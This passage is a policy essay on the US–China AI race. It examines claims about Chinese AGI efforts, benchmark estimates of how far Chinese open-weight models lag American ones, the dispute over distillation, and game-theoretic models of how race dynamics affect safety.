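People have used the claim that China has an AGI programme to argue for funding OpenAI and for starting a national project. Officials who believed it could also use it to justify more drastic steps. CNAS recommends that the United States conduct an exercise to test "when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. In May 2026, according to a commentary from Fudan University, Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued against selling American chips to China, citing the fear that it would reverse engineer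 them and "leapfrog" the United States.

This exercise could be valuable, and it is not a plan to attack. CNAS also wants diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI, and warns that the race could increase the risk of military conflict. Officials who had to decide in a simulation whether to sabotage a Chinese data centre might discover how little they would know about what was inside it. The value of the exercise depends largely on what the organisers tell the players at the start. If they say that China is about to build AGI, the players won't practise judging whether that is true, so a better exercise would include at least one false alarm.

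The arithmetic shows why. Suppose that analysts give a 10 percent chance that China has a secret AGI programme, and then satellites find an enormous new data centre. Suppose also that such a building would appear 90 percent of the time if there were a programme, and 30 percent of the time if Chinese companies were merely expanding. The probability of a programme rises to

*(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25*

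or 25 percent. The discovery has more than doubled the estimate, and the odds are still three to one that the building is an ordinary commercial one. At 25 percent it would be negligent not to collect more intelligence, strengthen the security of American labs and ask Beijing what the building is for. Sabotaging it would mean a three-in-four chance of attacking a company's data centre over a programme that did not exist, and the attack would give Beijing a good reason to start one.

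## How far behind are Chinese models? From DeepSeek to the distillation dispute

Outsiders can only guess what Chinese leaders want from AI, but anyone can test a Chinese model after its release. Several groups did so in 2026 and estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by anywhere from about two months to about eight. Most of these estimates were sound, and they differed because they measured different things.

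### The shock of R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem at length before it answers. R1 came close to o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek also let anyone download R1's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to run. A newsletter from that month, listed on the research group Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models*, put R1's cost at about a thirtieth of o1's. On 27 January Nvidia, whose chips American labs were buying in huge numbers, lost almost $600 billion in market value. Marc Andreessen, the investor who had worried about Chinese spies in American labs, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment".

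DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run of V3, the model from which it made R1. The technical report on V3 assumed a rent of $2 an hour for 2.788 million hours of chip time, which comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek wrote that this left out earlier research and experiments, and the figure also left out salaries and the price of the chips. The company later put the cost of the further training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000. DeepSeek had described the number accurately, but people compared it with the entire budgets of American labs. Many took R1 as proof that a company could build one of the world's best models for $5.6 million, just as Americans had taken Sputnik as proof of a Soviet lead in missiles.

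People soon used R1 to argue for policies that mostly predated it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote within days that R1 made controls on chip exports more important, while opponents of the controls said it proved that they had failed. Members of Congress proposed banning DeepSeek from government devices. In March OpenAI told the White House in a paper that R1 showed that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. The same paper asked for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted work, both of which OpenAI would probably have wanted even without DeepSeek.

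### Had experts underestimated Chinese labs?

Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that R1 came 130 days after the first closed model (one that users can reach only through its developer) with an equal score. That model was an early version of o1, which OpenAI released on 12 September 2024. Some prominent people had thought that China was much further behind. In April 2024 Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said that Chinese companies were perhaps two years behind the leading American ones. A month later Eric Schmidt, whose commission had warned about Chinese AI in 2021, put the American lead at two or three years.

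If Tsai was right, Chinese labs went from 24 months behind to about four in the nine months before R1. They would have had to make 29 months of progress in that time, 20 to narrow the gap and nine to keep pace with new American work. The gap was probably smaller than two years to begin with. But Tsai and Schmidt may have been thinking of whole industries, and R1 was one model from one unusually good lab.

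More accurate estimates existed by then. In December 2024, V3 had roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was seven months old, scoring 94.1 against 95.5 on the research firm SemiAnalysis's composite score. In January 2025, Amodei put V3 seven to ten months behind in the same essay that called for stricter controls.

After R1 some forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected the gap to close too soon. Jamie Dborin, founder of the company Doubleword, measured the lag between open and closed models and predicted that it would vanish on 3 December 2026 (*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*). On that day Raschka found that the best open model was 93 days behind. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap was smallest around the time of R1. Anyone who extended the trend from the years before R1 would have expected China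 to catch up sooner than it did.

### How to count a lag in months

Raschka's method is simple. Take the score of an open-weight model, find the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as well, and count the days since. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the latest model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, scored 337 on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September 2026. The lag depends on where the count stops:

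- 23 October, when Moonshot opened the model to paying developers: 52 days
- 4 November, when it published the weights: 64 days
- 3 December, when Raschka wrote: 93 days

The lag grew by 29 days between the last two dates simply because that much time had passed. It would have grown by the same amount if American labs had done no work in that period. A new Chinese release would shorten it immediately, so two honest journalists writing a week apart could report very different gaps.

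Testers can also give the gap in points. On 3 December the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, or 31 points more than Kimi. Epoch AI reports the gap on its own index in both months and points. In October 2025 it found that the best open models were on average three months and about 7 points behind. For the first months of 2026, Epoch AI (2026) found an average of four months and 8 points, so a reader could call the gap a third larger based on months or hardly changed based on points.

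Different indexes can also rate the same model differently. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) quotes Artificial Analysis's other index, the one it uses to compare new releases. Kimi scored 55 on that index, two points above Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58.

None of these counts includes unreleased models, and as Raschka notes, labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Correcting for this means taking the lag between releases, adding the time the American lab held its model back, and subtracting the time the Chinese lab did. If, hypothetically, Anthropic had held back Fable 5.1 for 90 days and Moonshot had held back K3.1 Pro for 30, the 52-day lag between releases would become a lag of 52 + 90 − 30 = 112 days between finished models. Outsiders don't know how long either lab held its model back. If Chinese labs have begun to hold back their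 best models, as Anthropic thinks, the public figures will overstate how far behind they are.

### Why the tests disagree

The estimated gap can depend more on the choice of test than on the choice of date. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind, level with OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model matched American models that were only two months old. A few of CAISI's results show how both findings could be true.

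| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-style mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

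The first two tests had become too easy to separate the models. DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6 at mathematics but fell well behind on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, and on the puzzles, which only a few outsiders may have seen. The LessWrong post found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model for public tests, and the questions can leak into its training data. Private tests may also favour skills in which Chinese labs are weaker.

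To combine its tests, CAISI treated them as one long exam. Its statistical model gives each AI model an ability, *θ*, and each question a difficulty, *δ*, and the chance of a correct answer is

*p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))*

A model has an even chance of answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then converted abilities to a scale on which each extra 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should correctly answer about 93 percent of the questions that DeepSeek has an even chance of answering. The result depends on CAISI weighting five fields equally, including mathematics and hacking. A company that wants a cheap model for answering science questions would weight them differently and might see almost no gap.

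CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, published the scores, and reproduced DeepSeek's own figure on the science questions to check that it was running the model properly. DeepSeek's selection of tests had no such safeguard. CAISI's safeguards matter because it may seem to have a reason to prefer a large gap, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip export controls.

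The same disagreement appeared in July, within a week of Moonshot launching Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro's predecessor, on the 16th. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported the next day that Kimi had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at coding web pages and other front-end work, in tests by the evaluator Arena. In *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026), Shen reported that analysts thought the model could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". On 23 July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American testing institutes, reported that Kimi trailed the best American models at hacking. In tests on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, Kimi never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any program on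 the victim's machine. The best American models managed it on 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5.

Axios' headline was threat inflation, since one front-end coding contest and a good place in a general ranking aren't enough evidence that a lead in "advanced AI" has gone. The article was more careful. It said Kimi had caught up with models that had led "just weeks ago", and predicted that newer American systems would restore some of the lead. Raschka measured Kimi K3's lag as 95 days on the day its weights came out.

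The gap in hacking is usually wider than the general one. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put two Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The newsletter Import AI (2026) adds that the four-month end comes from GLM-5.2, made by Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), which on 70 narrow tests performed most like an American model released 4.3 months earlier. On longer simulated attacks the gap was somewhat wider. In October Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the best open model at hacking, six to seven months behind.

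Part of that gap is deliberate. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro's skill at writing working attacks and reduced it before publishing the weights. A tester who saw only the lower score might conclude that Moonshot could not do better.

| Who measured, and when | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields, some private tests | about 8 months |
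| CAISI, from DeepSeek's own data | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tests that DeepSeek chose | about 2 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | best open models, general index | 4 months on average |
| AISI, by July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 93 days |

The figures cover four Chinese models, tested over eight months on different skills, so they don't contradict one another. Raschka, Epoch AI and AISI compare open models with closed ones, so their figures are about China only because the best open models are Chinese. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in December, almost twice as far behind as Kimi. So a newspaper that changed "open models" to "China" would be right about who leads among open models but would give the wrong reason for the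 leader's lag behind closed ones.

The best current estimate is that Chinese models anyone can download are about three months behind in general ability, with a longer lag on private tests and in hacking. Even a large lag in hacking is not very reassuring. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated break-in once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

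### The distillation dispute

If Chinese labs are only a few months behind despite having fewer good chips, they need some way to make up for the shortage. American officials and companies say distillation is a large part of how they do this. In distillation, developers train a smaller or weaker "student" model on a stronger "teacher" model's answers to questions or its work on tasks.

Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accused several Chinese companies of distilling their models on a wide scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, repeated the charge in an April memo. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he conceded the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals.

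In September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI went further in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation "the critical core" of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it. The advisory lists the American models the companies queried and the skills they wanted, and describes how they avoided detection by using resellers known as "transfer stations" and sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies thought it likely, which on the intelligence agencies' scale means a 55 to 80 percent chance, that the Chinese government knew about the distillation, which is different from having ordered it.

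This is much more specific than the claims about a Chinese AGI programme, and companies that run their own servers are well placed to spot suspicious accounts. But some of the details are odd. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled a list of models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but even then GPT-5 falls just outside their dates. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download for free.

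The larger problem is that the amount the companies copied doesn't show how much it helped them. The agencies inferred that distillation was the core of Chinese development from "the sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns, which they put at billions of tokens (words or parts of words) since late 2024. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion would be less than 0.1% of that. But a small set of good examples can still matter a great deal late in training, when developers teach a model to reason or write code.

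The agencies say that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but the release dates slightly limit how large a role that data could have played. Fable 5 appeared in June 2026 and Kimi K3 on 16 July, at most six and a half weeks later. That was long enough to collect Fable 5's answers and use them in the last stages of training, but hardly long enough to build a 2.8-trillion-parameter model on them.

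The agencies also called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of data acquired through distillation. The queries used to collect that data may have cost little. Willison's prices imply that Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, so ten billion tokens would cost $200,000. If the agencies meant the far larger sums that American companies spent creating the teacher models, their objection is stronger, though every company that learns from a competitor's product saves money in this way.

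### What the Chinese side answers

American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The regulators replied that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property. They made no firm commitment, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne. Distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use when the aim is to build a competing model.

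Moonshot denied that Kimi K3 was a copy and credited its own changes to the model's architecture. These included a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training) and a more efficient way for the model to keep track of long texts. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) argues that such changes obviously can't come from distillation. This is right, because a model's answers don't reveal how its developers designed it. But a company can still train an original design on another model's answers, so the changes don't refute the charge of distillation.

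She also argues that K3.1 Pro improved after American companies had strengthened their defences. If copying were the main source of Chinese progress, the lag should have grown once copying became harder. Instead it fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for K3.1 Pro, counting from the day each model's weights came out. According to Maier, Moonshot attributes the new model's gains to much more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Comparing the lags is a better test than anything the two governments have offered, but it relies on only one new release, and Moonshot could have gathered its data before the defences improved.

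Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and official documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. They published this openly and warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work. Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's models to produce training material in other languages. Reuters also found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for factories, though its documents contain no instruction for companies to distil American models.

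The documents prove that the practice is common but can't show how much of the narrowing it explains, and Reuters' sources disagreed about that. A US official said that Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people who knew how Chinese developers work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Settling the question would require a lab to train the same model with and without answers from American models and publish both results, which a company accused of copying has little reason to do.

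Distillation might even explain some of the weaknesses testers have found. The Decoder suggests it as a reason for Kimi K3's poor results at hacking. The public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with attacks, so a model trained on their answers can't learn from the ones they refuse to give.

### Catching up or copying

People can therefore use Kimi K3's release to argue that China is catching up, because the model was a few months behind the best American ones, or that China depends on America, because the model may have learned from Claude. Axios made both arguments in one article, telling readers that America's commanding lead was gone and, further down, that Kimi might "itself reflect the power of U.S. technology".

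If Chinese labs advance mostly by copying stronger models through distillation, they can follow closely but will struggle to take the lead, because once they are level they have no stronger model to copy. Better defences against copying should also make them fall back. If they mostly do their own engineering, such defences will make little difference and they could eventually take the lead. An official who calls distillation the core of Chinese AI has therefore given a reason to doubt that China is about to overtake the United States. Both claims could still be true, for example if a company copies until it is level and then innovates, but someone who makes both ought to explain how.

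The warning that Chinese models will take customers is stronger than the warning that they will overtake American ones, because a follower can take customers without ever leading. Kimi K3 cost 40 percent less than Claude Opus 4.8, which it beat in Arena's general ranking, and companies could run it on their own machines. Whether a cheap and nearly equal rival threatens American security or only American profits is a separate question, but talk of a race tends to merge the two threats. In an article by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, an analyst named Qian said that such beliefs, "whether fully substantiated or not", were leading Washington to see technological competition less as a matter of innovation and more as one of national security.

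Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that outlets can win a larger audience with the simpler story that China will "assuredly catch us", although the long-term outcome depends largely on whether open models earn enough to fund their successors.

### Who gains from a small gap, and who from a large one

Nvidia can cite a small gap as evidence that export controls have failed and that it should be free to sell to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in November 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind". A large gap would help the company nearly as much, because it could then argue that selling China a few more chips would do no harm.

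American labs have mixed interests. A close rival helps them ask the government for cheap power, light regulation or protection, but it also hurts their prices and, as Axios pointed out, the enormous valuations that rest on their technical edge. The distillation charge serves both interests. It presents the rival as close enough to worry Washington, but only because it copies a product that customers should still prefer. The labs' interest in the charge is a reason to want someone without a stake to examine their server logs. It isn't evidence that the charge is false, and the labs, which hold the logs, know more about it than anyone else.

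Supporters of export controls can cite any estimate of the gap in their favor. If the gap is small, they can argue that China is too close to be trusted with better chips, and if it is large, that the controls are working. Opponents can argue that a small gap shows the controls have failed and a large one shows they are unnecessary. Either side would be more persuasive if it said in advance what size of gap would change its mind.

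Chinese companies want customers and investors, so they generally prefer a small gap, and DeepSeek's choice of tests produced one. They also answer to an audience at home. 佘 writes that during two quiet months in the autumn of 2026, while American labs released one flagship after another, people began asking whether Chinese models were finished. 佘 greeted K3.1 Pro with the words "China is back". But a small gap can also cause these companies trouble. Within two months of Moonshot's success with Kimi K3, the FBI mentioned the company in an advisory.

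## A model of racing: when knowing more about a rival makes things worse

A lab that thinks a rival is close behind may take fewer precautions than one that thinks it has a comfortable lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model of this problem to show that a race can become more dangerous when the teams learn accurate facts about each other. Even an accurate warning might therefore do harm. With a little extra arithmetic, the same model also shows the effect of a false warning.

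### The rules of the race

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, with every value between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

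A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The model excludes teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own choice. They do this under three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows every team's capability.

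### The leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the leader's advantage Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by going below *s* − Δ, because it has to make up the whole gap by cutting precautions. Winning that way would be worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as

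*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the laggard to overtake, so it chooses a safety level *s* of Δ/*e*, capped at 1, as in the paper's formula. The laggard settles at *s* − Δ, where the scores are level and the tie goes to the leader, which would lose if it were any more careful.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 0.6. Now suppose a warning convinces both teams that the lead is only 0.1. Safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 0.8, although neither team's real capability has changed.

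### When only one side believes the warning

Armstrong and colleagues' formula can also be applied to mistaken beliefs, which they did not study. In the table below, the true lead is still 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. Each side acts on what it believes the lead to be and assumes that the other side believes the same.

| Leader thinks the lead is | Laggard thinks the lead is | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster |
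|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | leader | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | leader | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | leader | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | laggard | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | laggard | 0.8 |

If only the leader believes the false warning, the risk is the same as if both did, because the leader still wins and only the winner's precautions affect the risk. If only the laggard believes it, the risk is higher, because the laggard cuts its safety to 0.1 for what it thinks is a close race and beats the more careful leader, which doesn't know about the cut. If the leader noticed, it would lower its own safety to about 0.3 to stay in front, for a risk of 0.7. In this example, a warning that China has nearly caught up does the most damage if only the Chinese believe it, although Americans who give such warnings are usually addressing other Americans.

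In the last row, the leader is complacent. It thinks it has room to be careful, chooses a safety level of 0.8, and loses to a laggard whose safety level is 0.2. Underestimating the rival is then exactly as dangerous as overestimating it. But if the laggard sees that the leader is complacent, it can still win with a safety level just under 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to about 0.4.

A leader who correctly believes that a rival is far behind can be cautious. With a lead of 0.4 that both sides know about, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8 and still win, leaving a risk of only 0.2. A false warning that halved the apparent lead would triple that risk. But if the lead is much larger than enmity, modestly exaggerating the rival's progress doesn't change the risk. A leader who is 0.8 ahead but thinks it is 0.6 ahead can still choose complete safety.

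Nobody knows how to convert a lag of three or eight months into the model's units, so the model can't be used to estimate how dangerous the present race is.

### Why accurate information can hurt

The paper's formulas also give the average risk before chance assigns the capabilities. For two teams they work out as follows.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
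|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (*e* = 1), capability matters a lot (*μ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Moderate enmity (*e* = 0.5), capability matters little (*μ* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak. A reckless winner is therefore likely only when both teams are weak, which becomes rare as *μ* grows. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams also take big risks if their capabilities are close. With moderate enmity and a small *μ*, however, public information is safer than private information.

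Complete ignorance is safest in both rows, but it is hardly an option now that labs constantly test their own models. Increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk in the bottom right cell from 67 to 83 percent, which is discouraging because both countries have several serious labs.

### Adding luck

In the original model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced that rule with a chance of winning. They kept the assumptions about capability, safety and enmity, and limited the race to two states. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

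exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]

The number *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins 55 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 percent if it is 5, and 98 percent if it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because cutting corners gains more. Revealing capabilities makes the states compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but leads both to cut safety sharply if they turn out to be close. In the paper's main example, with enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public information is safer than private information while *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. The harm from openness does not keep growing, though. With no luck at all, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues put the risk in this example at about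 49 percent whether information is public or private.

So whether publishing a rival's true position is dangerous depends on how close the rival is and how much luck can still affect the outcome. Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about a similar question in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which states can't tell what their rivals have, and that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. Brundage replies that speed is itself the problem, because companies are already cutting corners to compete. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results give Kreps some support on transparency while the outcome is still uncertain, but much less once a small lead decides it.

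Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the history of the atomic bomb. Around 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans and British were much more confident that a bomb would work. The United States then spent heavily and tested one despite Edward Teller's worry that it might ignite the atmosphere. Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb".

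The missile gap fits the model less well. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the build-up by credibly revealing what it had, but the United States learned the truth in 1961 and still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The main danger in that race also came from the number of weapons, whereas in the model it comes from rushing a technology into use. Sputnik fits better. It showed Americans that they were close behind, and they hurried their delayed Vanguard satellite, which failed at its launch attempt that December. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

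They also warned that hype about fast, certain progress could make a race more dangerous than necessary. Their example was media talk of imminent human-level AI at a time when experts thought it was decades away. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that many people now expect human-level AI within ten years. An official who dismissed such talk in 2023 would have avoided overestimating the speed of progress but perhaps underestimated it instead.

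### Testing the assumptions

In both models, one winner takes the whole prize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the first country to build AGI would be able to dominate the others. They argue that a country with AI at level 30 might overpower one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Rivals can also stay close by stealing a model's weights or distilling its answers. If they are right, a narrow win is worth less, so there is less reason to cut corners to get one. An intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a huge one, but they reply that it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems, in which case no country would dominate.

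In another respect, assuming a single winner makes the race look too safe. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions also affect the outcome, both states took fewer precautions, because each bore the full burden of its own caution but received only part of the benefit. This version seems closer to AI, where several labs release powerful models within months of each other.

Both models assume that enmity is known and is the same for each side. In reality, the leader must guess how much the laggard would hate to lose. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that what one country considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to another. A warning can therefore do harm without making any claim about the gap. If talk of a Chinese "supervillain" and the Chinese reaction to it raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, a lead of 0.2 would support a safety level of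 only 0.25, and the risk would rise from 60 to 75 percent.

Politicians often assume, as the models do, that making AI safer slows its development. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Some people who favour racing argue instead that slowing down would delay safety work too, because research on controlling AI needs the most advanced models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next arrives. That reply is good if safety research is mainly short of time, but weaker if researchers learn little from today's models about more powerful ones.

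In the example with a lead of 0.2, both sides would gain from an agreement to be completely safe. Without one, the leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the laggard's is 0.2. If both could commit to complete safety, the leader would still win, and their payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5. But the laggard could then cheat, win with a safety level just under 0.8, and get almost 0.8 instead of 0.5, so the agreement depends heavily on verification. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a different bargain, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. This bargain needs no inspector to enforce it, but when the prize is large it works only for some sizes of gap.

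Finally, neither model lets a losing state attack. In both, a bigger lead generally means more safety. In practice, a state that expects to fall hopelessly behind may turn to sabotage or war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power starting a war over a rival's apparently harmless research, but they think it might take that risk if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself. They add that leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to attack. Warnings that persuade leaders to take superintelligence seriously could therefore make them more careful about safety but also more willing to use force.

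A competitor that is far behind might also gamble on an unsafe system. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states deciding whether to use a technology before they have made it safe. In the model, a larger gap increases the danger when the rivals are bitter enemies and reduces it otherwise. This partly reverses the result of Armstrong and colleagues, and it makes a wide American lead less reassuring than it looks.

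### The case against racing

Supporters of a race often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise this model. The table shows one country's payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

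They lower the payoff when both countries race because haste would make several kinds of catastrophe more likely. Even if researchers learned to make AI do what its makers want, someone could misuse it, a frightened rival could start a war, or people could gradually hand over control to AI. They also lower the payoff for racing alone because they doubt the winner would dominate, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

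That is true only in the strict sense. In the revised table, a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and does better by racing if its rival races. It therefore loses nothing by racing unless its choice affects what the rival does.

The case against racing therefore depends on whether one country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. Suppose the rival has a 90 percent chance of racing if one's own country races. With the revised payoffs, holding back is better only if it lowers that chance below 60 percent. The authors intend the payoff numbers to show only an order of preference, so the 60 percent figure is illustrative, but some such threshold must exist. They argue that restraint does influence the rival, because a country that races convinces its rival that racing is necessary. They take no position on what to do about a rival who is certain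 to race.

They also look at deterrence, in which each country threatens to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. This might give countries more time, but better algorithms would eventually make huge, easily targeted data centres unnecessary. If labs became good at resisting hackers, countries might be able to threaten them only with missiles.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* shares two of its three authors with the earlier paper, so the two papers are not independent. It says that a race would expose the United States to three dangers: losing the race, provoking a war, and losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues warn, as Transformer's article does, that American talk of a race could push Beijing into one. They recommend that the United States share its safety discoveries, as it did when it gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised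 use of nuclear weapons. A country has good reason to share such discoveries, since it would also suffer if a rival lost control of its AI.

### The case for keeping a lead

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner called for an American crash programme and made a safety argument for it. Aschenbrenner wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the United States could use part of that lead for extra safety work at the most dangerous moment. The formula of Armstrong and colleagues supports this, since a leader can choose complete safety if its advantage is at least as large as the enmity between the teams.

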